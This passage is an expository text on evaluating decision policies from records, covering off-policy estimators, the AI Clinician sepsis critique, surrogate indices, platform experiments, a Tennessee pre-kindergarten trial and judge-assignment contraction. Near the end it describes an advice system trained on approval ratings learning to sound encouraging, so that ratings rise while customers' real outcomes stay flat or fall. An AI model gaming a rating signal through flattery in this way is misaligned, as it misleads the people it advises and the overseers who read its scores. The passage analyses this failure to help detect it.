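Hidden confounders bias all three estimators. In the earlier case where 35% of the refused applicants in group B would have defaulted, approving everyone would lead to about 186 defaults: the 60 on record, 3 from the refused applicants in group A and about 123 from those in group B. The direct method, weighting and the doubly robust estimator all still give 140.

The doubly robust estimator combines two models, and both use only the recorded features. The outcome model is wrong about the refused applicants because it was trained on people who impressed the officers. The propensities are also wrong, because a reliable applicant in group B had more than a 30% chance of approval and an unreliable one had less. With a million applicants, the estimator would produce a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong answer. An analyst can use the sensitivity bounds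 described earlier to gauge how large this error might be, but none of the three estimators removes it.

### Ten decisions in a row

A hospital patient may receive a new treatment decision every few hours, and the late outcome, survival, depends on all of them. The weight for a patient's history is the product of the ratios at each step:

w = (π₁/π₀ at step 1) × (π₁/π₀ at step 2) × … × (π₁/π₀ at the last step).

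If the candidate recommends exactly one option at each step, the weight becomes zero as soon as the doctor does something else. Suppose doctors agree with the candidate half the time at each of ten steps. The chance of agreement throughout is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about 10 of 10,000 histories match. One extra death among those ten patients raises estimated mortality by ten percentage points. The hospital would need about a million patients to get 1,000 matching histories. With 90% agreement at each step, nearly 3,500 of the original 10,000 would match.

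Fitted Q-evaluation avoids multiplying weights by applying the direct method one step at a time. It fits a model of the outcome at the last step, uses that model's predictions as the outcomes for the step before, and works back to the start. This uses every patient's record, but any error in the model for the last step carries into the models for all earlier steps. The method also provides no evidence about treatments that doctors never gave.

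### Why the policy with the best estimate disappoints

So far the lender has chosen its candidate before seeing any estimates. Developers more often search through many policies for the one with the highest estimate, which introduces a further bias.

Suppose the lender sorts applicants into 100 narrow categories, has made five loans in each, and faces a true default rate of 25% in every category, the rate at which the earlier $1,000 gains and $3,000 losses cancel out. The chance that five borrowers all repay is 0.75⁵, or 24%, so about 24 categories will show no defaults. A policy that lends only in those categories has an estimated profit of $1,000 per loan and a true average profit of zero. Each category's estimate was unbiased before the lender chose among them, but choosing the highest estimates made the policy's estimated profit too high.

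The error can accumulate over a sequence of decisions. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates an option's value as its immediate result plus the highest value predicted for any option at the next step. If one of those predictions is too high, perhaps because doctors almost never tried that option, the overestimate spreads back to every earlier decision that could lead there.

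The usual remedy is to penalise options with little evidence. The lender could subtract two standard errors from each category's estimated profit. A single loan's profit has a standard deviation of about $1,730 here, so the standard error is about $775 with five loans and $77 with 500. A category with five past loans, all repaid, has an estimated profit of $1,000, but the $1,550 penalty reduces its score to −$550. A category with 500 past loans and a 20% default rate has an estimated profit of $200 and scores about +$45. The lender therefore approves applicants in the second category and refuses those in the first.

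Conservative Q-learning applies this idea to sequences of decisions by lowering the predicted value of options that the learned policy favours but the records seldom contain. A cruder remedy is to forbid rare options. Either way, the learned policy stays close to past practice. If borrowers in one of the lender's small categories would repay every time, the penalty keeps the lender from finding out, unless it deliberately lends to more of them to test this.

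### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment decisions from hospital records concerned sepsis, a severe infection that leads to organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. In 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, described a system trained on 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston. The system used 48 measurements to sort patients into 750 states, and every four hours it chose one of five dose levels for fluids and one of five for vasopressors. Each admission was scored +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

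The team built 500 versions, picked the one with the best lower confidence limit, and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. The estimated value of the learned policy was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. Patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones also had the lowest mortality.

Taken at face value, a gap of 27.6 points on a scale from −100 to +100 means roughly 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Only about 16 in 100 patients in the test hospitals died, so the policy would have had to prevent most of those deaths by changing the doses of two familiar treatments. The team wrote that efforts to find new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed to reduce mortality. An estimate that large is a reason to check the method before crediting the policy.

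Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had carried out such a check a few months earlier in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. The group, which included three members of the AI Clinician team, built a similar system from the same Boston database and counted the test patients whose entire treatment matched a given policy.

| | Patients | Average number of four-hour steps |
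|---|---|---|
| All test patients | 3,855 | 13 |
| Match the doctors' most common choice in every state | 167 | 6 |
| Match the learned policy | 25 | 3.7 |

The comparison therefore depended on about 25 people with unusually short stays. Even a policy that copied the doctors' most common choices matched only 4% of the patients.

One of the weighted estimators ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others. The only patients who matched that policy were those who received neither, and they were already less ill. The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm gave a higher value to minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried on them.

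The direct method had a different problem. Its fitted model scored the learned policy at about 70, but a policy that saved every patient would have scored only about 50 with the average length of stay. A doubly robust estimator also favoured the learned policy, but the advantage disappeared with an estimator that did not use the model. The apparent gain may therefore have come from the model overestimating the policy's value.

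Gottesman and colleagues also tested the argument that patients do best when their doses are close to the recommended ones. They drew the same graph of mortality against distance from the recommended dose for policies of random doses and no treatment. Both produced a similar curve, with mortality lowest where the actual dose matched the recommendation. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most of the recommended doses were small, so patients far from the recommendation were mainly the very ill.

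The recommendations were unstable. When the researchers repeated the sorting of patients into 100 states from a different random start, the resulting policy agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. A policy that varies this much is very unlikely to be the single best treatment plan that could be learned from the data.

Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician paper on similar grounds, including the high score of the no-treatment policy. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-treatment estimate used only the healthiest patients, whereas their policy recommended more vasopressors than doctors had given, so its score couldn't have come from untreated patients. They also reported that doctors had chosen the recommended option more than 5% of the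 time in 513 of the 750 states, and stressed that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use.

The first point is fair, but it doesn't show which patients matched the learned policy or whether they were typical. If doctors choose the recommended option 5% of the time at each step, they choose it twice in a row for only 1 patient in 400, so very few patients would match the policy over a whole stay. The team had also softened the policy for the evaluation, so that it chose the recommended option 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining options. This prevents weights of exactly zero, but with 24 other options, one disagreement still makes a history's weight thousands of times smaller.

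*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), again written partly by members of the AI Clinician team, concludes that these methods are most reliable for refining existing practice and that the effective sample is too small for discovering new treatments.

### Hospital studies from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since adopted many of the remedies. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses conservative Q-learning and tests its policy on a second hospital database. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* limits its recommendations to treatment intensities that doctors had actually used, and describes its policy as a hypothesis for trials to test. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients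 With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) offers a standard procedure because earlier work often risked overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations. Testing on a second database can reveal overfitting to one hospital, but it is less useful against hidden confounders, since doctors everywhere react to how ill a patient looks.

Effective samples are still small. *Smart Imitator* (2025) compares seven learned policies for sepsis, with effective samples ranging from 80 to 1,266, against 37,915 for the doctors' policy. The best learned policy had a projected mortality of 11.9%, based on an effective sample of 860, compared with 21.4% under the doctors.

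The study's two measures also conflict. On a weighted value estimate, where higher is better, four of the seven policies scored below the doctors' 9.40. Yet the projected mortality for those four was 15–19%, well below the doctors' 21.4%. Unless the value score reflects something quite different from survival, at least one of the measures must be misleading.

A 2025 study known as OVISS used reinforcement learning to decide when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in septic shock. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, reports that the study covered more than 14,000 patients and projected a 19% reduction in the odds of death. The guide explains how to judge such a result with an E-value, which measures how strongly a hidden confounder would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to account for the whole result. In the guide's example the E-value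 is 1.46, so each association would need a risk ratio of only 1.46. A doctor's unrecorded impression of how fast a patient is deteriorating could easily be that influential.

A high E-value is no guarantee either. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied 44,894 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. The learned policy chose among six drug strategies, and the main outcome was disability after three months, scored from 0 to 6. Weighting would have left an effective sample of about 94 patients, so Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation. The table shows the policy's estimated gain over the doctors' decisions, on a scale where one point of disability equals 0.167. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no real difference.

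| Outcome in the evaluation | Estimated gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| The same, with both parts adjusted for the patient's initial condition | 0.0025 | 0.29 |
| Disability at one year | 0.0133 | 0.001 |
| The same, adjusted for the patient's initial condition | −0.0004 | 0.84 |

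The second result had an E-value of 18.37, so only an extremely strong hidden confounder could have explained it. But the result disappeared when Rhee subtracted from each patient's outcome the outcome a model had predicted from facts known before treatment. In principle, this subtraction should not affect the comparison, because both policies treat the same patients and each patient's prediction is the same under either policy. The change suggests that the evaluation had not fully adjusted for how ill the patients were at the start, even though that information was on file.

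Rhee estimates that the adjustment could have removed up to 27% of a real benefit, too little to change the conclusion. The doctors in these hospitals already followed guidelines closely, so there may have been little to gain. The largest unadjusted estimate was only 0.08 of a point of disability.

In the same study, over about 450 training runs, the learning algorithms predicted values for their policies that were 5 to 131 times the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation, a separate evaluation method. A hospital that relied on those predictions would have expected a large improvement where there was probably none.

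### When the late outcome is years away

All of these estimators require the late outcome, so a lender with five-year loans could apply them only to old loans. Several methods are designed to make better use of early results, such as missed payments in the first six months. Each relies on an assumption about how early results relate to late ones.

Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, start from old records that include the decision, the early result s and the late outcome. In place of the usual weight, they use the ratio of how common each early result would be under the two policies:

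w(x, s) = P(s | x, candidate policy) / P(s | x, past policy).

Suppose a lender randomly assigned 200 of 1,000 similar borrowers to weekly repayments and the rest to monthly ones, and now wants to know what would happen if everyone paid weekly. Ordinary weighting uses only the 200 weekly borrowers, each with a weight of 5. The lender could instead weight all borrowers by whether they missed a payment in the first six months. If 90% of weekly borrowers and 80% of monthly borrowers missed none, the overall share who missed none is 82% under the old policy and 90% under the new one. Those borrowers get a weight of 0.90/0.82, or 1.10, and the others get 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. All 1,000 records now contribute, and the effective sample size rises from 200 to 958.

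The gain depends on treating weekly and monthly borrowers with the same early record as interchangeable. Saito and colleagues add an outcome model to correct for remaining differences, and prove that the estimate is unbiased if either of two conditions holds. One is that the repayment plan affects later default only through the early record. The other is that the model correctly predicts the difference in late outcomes between the two plans for borrowers with the same features and early record, even if it gets both default rates wrong.

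The method was tested on a music streaming service, where about four million users received one of three recommendation policies for three weeks. The early results were clicks, likes and streams after one week, and the late outcome was streams in the third week. The ordinary doubly robust estimator had a squared error 9–15% larger than that of the new method, measured against the results of the full experiment. This is a real test because the answer was known, but the improvement is modest, and lenders usually wait longer than three weeks for outcomes.

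Weighting by decisions fails completely when the new policy includes an option that nobody has tried, such as a new drug. In *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024) propose running the new policy for a short time and comparing patients' early progress with that of past patients whose full results are known. They assume that two patients with the same early history have the same expected future, whether they continue under the new policy or the old one. Past patients must also have shown every pattern of early progress that the new policy produces.

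The first assumption can fail badly. Nam and colleagues give the example of two policies that lead to identical states until the last step, where one earns 100 and the other earns nothing. Similarly, borrowers whose loan had small monthly payments and a huge final one would look reliable until the last month.

In computer simulations of HIV and sepsis treatment, the method did much better than projecting early results forward. After a tenth of the HIV treatment period, its error score was between 51 and 67, depending on the version, compared with about 400 for the projections. The method of Saito and colleagues scored 68. After a quarter of the period, however, projecting the most recent result forward was the most accurate method because most simulated patients had stabilized, though real patients may be less predictable.

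Nam, Chandak and Brunskill (2024), in *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions*, make similar assumptions and add that the value of a result depends only on the patient's condition, whatever treatment produced it. One of their two methods also assumes that a patient's next condition depends only on the current condition and the treatment. They suggest using such forecasts to stop a harmful policy early. A false alarm does less harm there than adopting a bad policy for years, so the forecast doesn't have to be as accurate.

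A lender may also have complete outcomes for some people and only early results for others. *Policy Learning for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) allows for this, assuming that there are no hidden confounders, that every kind of person had some chance of each option, and that whether the late outcome is missing depends only on the recorded features, the decision and the early result. People who drop out because treatment is going badly therefore cause no bias if the early result captures how badly it is going.

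For unfinished loans, this means a 2025 borrower with a clean first year must be as likely to default later as a 2019 borrower with the same features and the same clean year. This no longer holds if something changes the risk of default in the later years of a loan, such as a recession or a rise in interest rates, and lenders cannot foresee such a change from the early payments alone.

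## Short-term measures tested against long-run trials

Surrogates are short-term stand-ins for a late outcome. A lender, for example, can use early payments to predict later defaults. Schools use test scores in the same way, and cancer researchers use tumour size.

The streaming-service test in the previous section covered only three weeks, but some randomised trials have recorded both early measures and an outcome years later. Researchers can set the late outcome aside, predict the treatment's effect on it from the early measures, and then compare the prediction with the measured effect. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method that most of these tests use.

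### Two datasets and three assumptions

The two-step method combines an experiment with older records. The experiment shows whether each participant received the programme (W = 1 or 0), as well as each participant's surrogates S and background X, but not yet the late outcome Y. The older records contain S, X and Y, but not W.

1. Use the older records to predict Y from S and X. This prediction, μ(S, X), is the surrogate index.
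2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment, and subtract the untreated group's average from the treated group's.

If the prediction is a weighted sum of the surrogates, the second step amounts to multiplying the programme's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's weight and adding the results.

The answer equals the true effect under three assumptions. Below, ⊥ means "is independent of", | means "among people with the same", and P is the dataset a person belongs to.

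- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same background, chance decides who receives the programme. A randomised trial guarantees this.
- Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X in the experiment. For two people with the same surrogates and background, the expected late outcome is the same even if only one of them received the programme. The programme must therefore affect the late outcome only through the surrogates.
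- Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X. The link between the surrogates and the late outcome is the same in the experiment as in the older records.

There must also be overlap, which here means that the older records include people like everyone in the experiment. The derivation is then short:

E[Y | S, X, W, experiment] = E[Y | S, X, experiment] = E[Y | S, X, older records] = μ(S, X).

The first equals sign follows from surrogacy, and the second follows from comparability. The average index in each group therefore equals the average late outcome that group will have, and the difference between the two averages is the programme's effect.

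Athey and colleagues prove that an analyst cannot test the assumptions with these two datasets, because neither contains both W and Y. The analyst has to argue for the assumptions or test them on other data.

### How a helpful programme can turn out harmful

Suppose a school programme raises the pass rate in an exam from 50% to 60%. In older records, 60% of pupils who passed had a job five years later, compared with 40% of those who failed. Passing is associated with a 20-percentage-point higher employment rate, and the programme helps 10 more pupils in every 100 to pass, so the index predicts a gain of 2 percentage points in employment.

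Now suppose the extra lessons replaced a work placement, and that losing the placement lowers every pupil's chance of a job by 3 points.

| | No programme | Programme, as predicted | Programme, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Later employed, among those who passed | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| Later employed, among those who failed | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Later employed, all pupils | 50% | 52% | 49% |

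The true effect is −1 point. The programme improves the surrogate, and the surrogate is associated with better outcomes, but the programme makes the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It occurs here because the lost placement affects employment without affecting the pass rate, which violates surrogacy.

The breakdown level here is a direct harm of 2 points, since anything larger would outweigh the predicted gain. If an analyst assumes only that the direct effect is at most 3 points in either direction, the programme's true effect lies between −1 and +5 points.

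The prediction can fail even without a direct effect, because the 20-point advantage may not all be due to passing. Conscientious pupils are more likely both to pass and to find work. If passing itself adds only 5 points, the programme's gain is 0.5 points instead of 2. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method for cases like this, in which an unrecorded trait affects both the surrogate and the late outcome.

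Old data can also exaggerate the link if later investments raised the late outcome, because the index counts this increase as an effect of the early measures (*Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments*, 2021). Suppose 8 of the 20 points came from an apprenticeship scheme that accepted only pupils who had passed. If the scheme has since closed, passing is now worth 12 points and the programme's predicted gain should be 1.2 points.

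Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates together, since each can capture a causal path that the others miss. Smaller classes, for example, may raise earnings partly by improving social skills, which a maths test doesn't measure. In the school example, recording whether each pupil had a work placement would have helped, but somebody would have had to think of it in advance.

### Nine years of employment from six quarters

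The main test by Athey and colleagues uses Greater Avenues to Independence, a California job-training programme from the late 1980s. A randomised trial in Riverside offered the programme to 4,405 welfare recipients and withheld it from another 1,040. Over nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

The older records came from 13,725 people in similar trials in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The researchers ignored who had received training there. They predicted nine-year employment from early employment, earnings and welfare payments, then applied the prediction to Riverside. The table compares this method with assuming that the early effect on employment would last.

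| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| Actual nine-year effect | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Riverside pushed people to take any job they could find, so the effect was large at first and then shrank. The index allowed for this because people in the other counties who found work early did not all keep it. With six quarters of data, the index also came close for earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the actual gain was $249.

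The index's standard error was also 35% smaller than that of the nine-year result, because the prediction leaves out changes in employment unrelated to the early record. This extra precision is real only if surrogacy holds, since the standard error doesn't account for the chance that the surrogacy assumption is wrong.

With the full nine years of data, Athey and colleagues could test the assumptions. After six quarters, knowing who had received training added almost nothing to the prediction of nine-year employment, which supports surrogacy. Comparability did not hold, because people in Riverside later worked about 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same early records. If that gap was the same for trained and untrained people, it would cancel out in the comparison between them, which may be why the prediction was still accurate.

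The success depended heavily on these assumptions. Without assuming surrogacy, the six-quarter data are consistent with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points, so they don't determine whether the programme helped. No one in Riverside could have known at the time that six quarters would be enough, either. The index was still rising with each new quarter of data, and an analyst who stopped after the first would have predicted about a sixth of the true effect. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-run results, which future job-training programmes could use.

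This was also a favourable case, because early employment naturally predicts later employment and the nine-year average includes the six quarters used to predict it.

### Nine trials in development economics

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) repeated the exercise on nine trials in poorer countries, with follow-ups of 5 to 20 years. The programmes included cash grants in Uganda and Sri Lanka, deworming pills in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan. The older records came from each trial's own control group, which made comparability much easier to satisfy than it would be for an agency that had to borrow records from another place or decade.

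The index still underestimated the long-run effects, which averaged 0.105 standard deviations, by about 0.05 on average. Its typical error, excluding sampling noise, was about 0.10 standard deviations, nearly as large as the average effect. Its standard errors averaged only 52% of those from the actual long-run results, so its estimates were often precise but inaccurate.

Bernard and colleagues think the main problem was missing surrogates. A deworming programme might raise adult income through both schooling and social skills, and an index that includes only schooling counts only part of the benefit. They also note that the predictions varied much less than the real outcomes. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because even a perfect index leaves out the variation that early measures can't explain.

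They suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This seems risky because the errors varied widely around their average, and in eight of the nine trials the estimates also tended to shrink towards zero. Such shrinkage would make the index understate the harm of a harmful programme, where caution matters most.

In these trials, the correlation between predicted and actual late outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92, but a higher correlation did not go with a smaller error in the estimated effect. A child's family background, for instance, may predict adult income very well, but a deworming pill doesn't change family background. An institution that picks the index that best predicts the late outcome in old data could therefore forecast outcomes very well and still learn little about whether its programme works.

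Adding background information such as household wealth made most versions of the index slightly worse. The researchers think that leaving wealth out exaggerated the link between early and late outcomes, which happened to offset some of the underestimate. They advise against relying on this offset. Programmes with several components had larger errors than simple ones (0.107 against 0.059), but with only 16 programmes the difference could be due to chance.

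The nine trials may also make the method look better than it is. Researchers usually pay for a long follow-up when the early results look good and seem likely to last, so trials whose early gains disappeared may be missing.

### Two weeks against two months

Technology companies can test surrogates far more often because they run so many experiments. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 experiments on Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 variants in total. They used the first 14 days of a measure to predict its daily average over 63 days, then checked whether the predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion.

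Predictions from two weeks of data agreed with the two-month results about 95% of the time. Agreement was high partly because about 79% of the two-month results showed no significant effect, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have been right that often. The two-month average also includes the two weeks used to predict it.

The results for launching a change are more informative. For every 100 improvements that two months of data would have identified, using the index would have led to the launch of 65. It would also have led to the launch of about 17 variants that had no significant benefit at two months, but never one that was significantly harmful.

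This trade-off is good for Netflix. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running 53% more experiments would make up for the missed improvements, and cutting each test from two months to two weeks leaves room for up to four times as many tests. A school district can't make up for a wrong decision about early education by running more trials the following month.

Short-term measures can lead to the same decisions as long-run trials even if the assumptions behind them are false. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) examined 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. If surrogacy and comparability held and the links were linear, the formula that turns early outcomes into later outcomes should also turn early effects into later effects. A joint test rejected this prediction (p ≈ 0.00002).

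Their alternative treats each past experiment, rather than each person, as one observation. It predicts a new experiment's effect on day 55 from the day-55 effects of past experiments that had a similar pattern of effects over the first 20 days. This doesn't require knowing how the change worked, as long as it behaves like the earlier ones. Hartog and colleagues report that it predicted better than comparable methods based on outcome levels, but they lacked the individual records to compare it directly with the surrogate index. The method needs many completed long experiments, which hospitals and courts seldom have.

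Sometimes the real outcome is already available but too noisy to settle the matter. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, combines the two in a weighted average:

a × (effect on the surrogate) + (1 − a) × (effect on the real outcome).

The best value of a depends on the size of the experiment and the quality of the surrogate. It falls towards zero as the experiment grows, because a large enough experiment measures the real outcome precisely. If early payments and final defaults lead to different conclusions about a new loan, a small lender might still give the early payments some weight, but a very large one should rely on the defaults.

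### Where platforms see the sign change

A company can tolerate a surrogate that gets the size of an effect wrong if it gets the direction right. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. Microsoft had earlier looked for an experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later significant in the other, and found none.

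The participants named three exceptions. One is aggressive monetisation in games, which raises revenue until players leave. Another is pricing, where early results can mislead because customers book different numbers of days ahead. The best documented is a change in how much weight a platform gives to content quality.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time on the site fell | After a year, time was higher than without the change |
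| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking for a group of users | After a month, activity was higher on most measures | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was up |

In each case, the lower-quality version held people's attention at first, and the better one held it later. Similarly, when Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, users put more effort into refining their searches, which could look like greater interest, but they gradually came back less often.

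The claim that reversals are rare rests largely on the participants' experience. They thought the published literature exaggerates how common reversals are because a reversal makes a better story. This is plausible, but they also agreed that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad, so the experiments that run long are not a random sample.

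Participants distrusted indices built from ordinary user records. People with more free time use a service more now and later, which makes early use look more influential than it is. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on such records often gave biased estimates, some with the wrong sign.

### Pre-kindergarten in Tennessee

The clearest reversal in a public service comes from a randomised trial of Tennessee's free pre-kindergarten programme for four-year-olds from low-income families. At 79 sites with more applicants than places, applicants received offers at random. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children’s Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 of these applicants to sixth grade, when most were about 12.

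| Time of measurement | Children offered a place, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| End of pre-kindergarten | Clearly higher test scores, especially in literacy |
| End of kindergarten | Little difference |
| Third grade | Lower scores, significantly so in maths and science |
| Sixth grade | Lower scores in reading, maths and science, by a wider margin |

By sixth grade, the children who had attended the programme also had more disciplinary offences and slightly worse attendance. About 11.7% of them were receiving special education, compared with 8.4% of the others. The difference in special education could be partly because the programme gave schools an extra year to identify children who needed help.

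Children with higher scores at age five generally do better in school later, so almost any index built from the early tests would have predicted a lasting benefit. To learn that the prediction was wrong, the state would have had to wait four years for the third-grade tests.

The early scores come from a smaller group of 1,076 children whose parents had agreed to extra testing, and many parents never answered the request. This selection probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the later results for that group were similar to those for the whole sample. The findings on special education and serious offences weakened when the researchers filled in missing data, but the test-score results held up.

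Nobody knows why the effect reversed. The programme met nine of the ten quality standards then in use, and its early gains compared well with those in other states. Children who attended did not go on to worse schools than those who did not. In the smaller group, 63% of the children who did not attend stayed at home with a parent, relative or other carer, so perhaps they gained something there that the early tests didn't measure. In surrogate index terms, that would be a direct effect outside the surrogates, like the lost work placement.

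Sixth-grade scores are also only surrogates for adult outcomes, and they can mislead. Durkin and colleagues describe research on Head Start, the federal preschool programme, that compared siblings. Among children born between 1976 and 1986, those who had attended did better as adults even though their advantage in test scores had faded. A later study of more recent Head Start children found mostly negative effects, including lower employment. These comparisons were not randomised, and parents may have had reasons for sending one child and not another. But they are a reason not to declare the Tennessee programme a lifelong failure based on tests at age 12.

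Other early-education trials found gains that faded without reversing. In a national randomised trial of Head Start, the early advantage in language and literacy had disappeared by the end of kindergarten. Winning a lottery for a popular pre-kindergarten place in Boston made no difference to third-grade scores, but 72% of the children who lost attended another of the city's programmes, so the comparison was weak.

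### From weeks on a platform to years in a public service

The platform evidence and the Tennessee trial are compatible. Reversals can be rare across thousands of small changes to an app and still occur in an important public programme. One trial can't show how common reversals are in public services, and the Tennessee trial is famous partly because its result was so surprising.

In the successful tests, the surrogate and the late outcome were much the same thing. Netflix predicted a daily measure from its values on earlier days, and the California study predicted employment mostly from employment. A school that uses test scores to predict earnings, or a court that uses missed appointments to predict serious crime, depends on a longer chain of causes, with more points at which something outside the surrogate can affect the outcome. Length of time is probably not the main difference, since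 the job-training index worked over nine years, and Bernard and colleagues found no clear link between the size of the error and the number of years ahead.

Platforms also make small changes that they can reverse. If a new ranking algorithm has done badly after six months, the company can restore the old one for the same users, but a child goes through pre-kindergarten only once. Because large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, they can also learn which surrogates have worked for which kind of change. Even then, workshop participants said that an index learned from one kind of experiment, such as notifications, could be very misleading for another, such as ranking. Bail and medicine differ from streaming recommendations far more than those two kinds of experiment differ from each other.

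The exceptions may carry over better than the general rule. Games that squeeze their players and sites that promote clickbait gain now by using up goodwill they will need later. A lender that raises its fees or a clinic that shortens its appointments could do the same, and its early figures would look good for the same reason. This is only an analogy, but it gives an institution a way to sort its proposals. A surrogate is better suited to judging a change that does more of what the late outcome requires than one that could improve the early figures at the expense of the later ones.

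### Why approval is an especially weak surrogate

Immediate ratings of advice are likely to fail the surrogacy assumption because people give them before acting on the advice. People who are content for other reasons may also both rate advice higher and have better outcomes, which would make ratings correlate with outcomes even if the advice had no effect.

Training a system on the ratings also creates a problem that the workshop participants called "metric gaming". A company might find that people who are active on day 7 are usually still active on day 60. If it then sends everyone a notification on day 7, activity that day will rise, but it will no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did in the old data.

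Suppose that half of a bank's customers used to rate its advice highly. Of those customers, 90% repaid their loans, compared with 80% of the rest, so the overall repayment rate was 85%. The bank then trains a system to earn high ratings, and 90% of customers now rate the advice highly. If the repayment rate in each group stayed the same, the overall rate would rise to 89%.

If the system earns the extra ratings only by sounding more encouraging, every customer repays as before and the overall rate stays at 85%. The satisfied group now includes many customers who would have been dissatisfied before, so its repayment rate falls from 90% to about 86%. The rating has become a worse predictor because the system learned to raise it. If the encouragement also leads some customers to borrow more than they can afford, repayment falls below 85% while ratings rise. Satisfaction rose and real benefit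 fell in a similar way in the RLHS shopping experiments.

This is Goodhart's law again, and it can affect any surrogate, as when teachers teach to the test. Early loan payments are harder to manipulate, because a borrower has to find the money. A system that writes advice, however, controls the words people rate, and it may produce wording that no human adviser ever used. Old records can't show what high ratings mean when a system has obtained them in a new way.

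Adding more measures helps up to a point. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertisement designed to attract clicks. Clicks alone would make it look successful, but the time people then spend on the website would suggest that they weren't interested in the product. A bank could likewise combine ratings with early payments. But if it trained the system on the combined score, the system could still raise that score through the ratings alone, so the bank would do better to keep some measures out of training and use them only as a check.

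Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long-run experiments. For a system trained on approval, the experiment has to follow people who received that system's advice, because the link between ratings and outcomes under earlier advisers may no longer apply, and each round of retraining can change it again.

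## Natural experiments from cases assigned by chance

Surrogates can shorten the wait for an outcome, but only for people the institution approved, admitted or released. For everyone else, the records alone may only narrow the outcome rate to a range. Courts can often learn more because they assign each case to whichever judge is on duty, so similar defendants come before lenient and strict judges more or less by chance. The lenient judges release some defendants whom the strict judges would detain, and the outcomes of those releases are recorded.

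Suppose a duty roster assigns 100 defendants to each of two judges, so the two caseloads are alike apart from luck. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear in court. The stricter judge releases 80, of whom 15 fail to appear, and jails the other 20, so their outcomes are unknown. Comparing the two judges suggests that releasing ten more people leads to about three more missed appearances. If the stricter judge jails everyone the lenient judge would jail plus ten others, then about seven of those ten would have appeared in court had they been released.

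### Contraction

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues turned this idea into a method called contraction, which compares a model with a judge. The analyst ranks the lenient judge's 90 releases by the model's predicted risk and removes the ten riskiest, as though the court had jailed them. If six of those ten had failed to appear, the remaining 80 include 12 failures, three fewer than the stricter judge's 80 releases.

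| | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Stricter judge | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the model's ten | 80 | 12 |

The analyst doesn't have to guess outcomes, because all 90 people were released and the court knows who returned to court. The number of releases has to be the same, because any rule that jails more people will have fewer failures, even if it selects them poorly.

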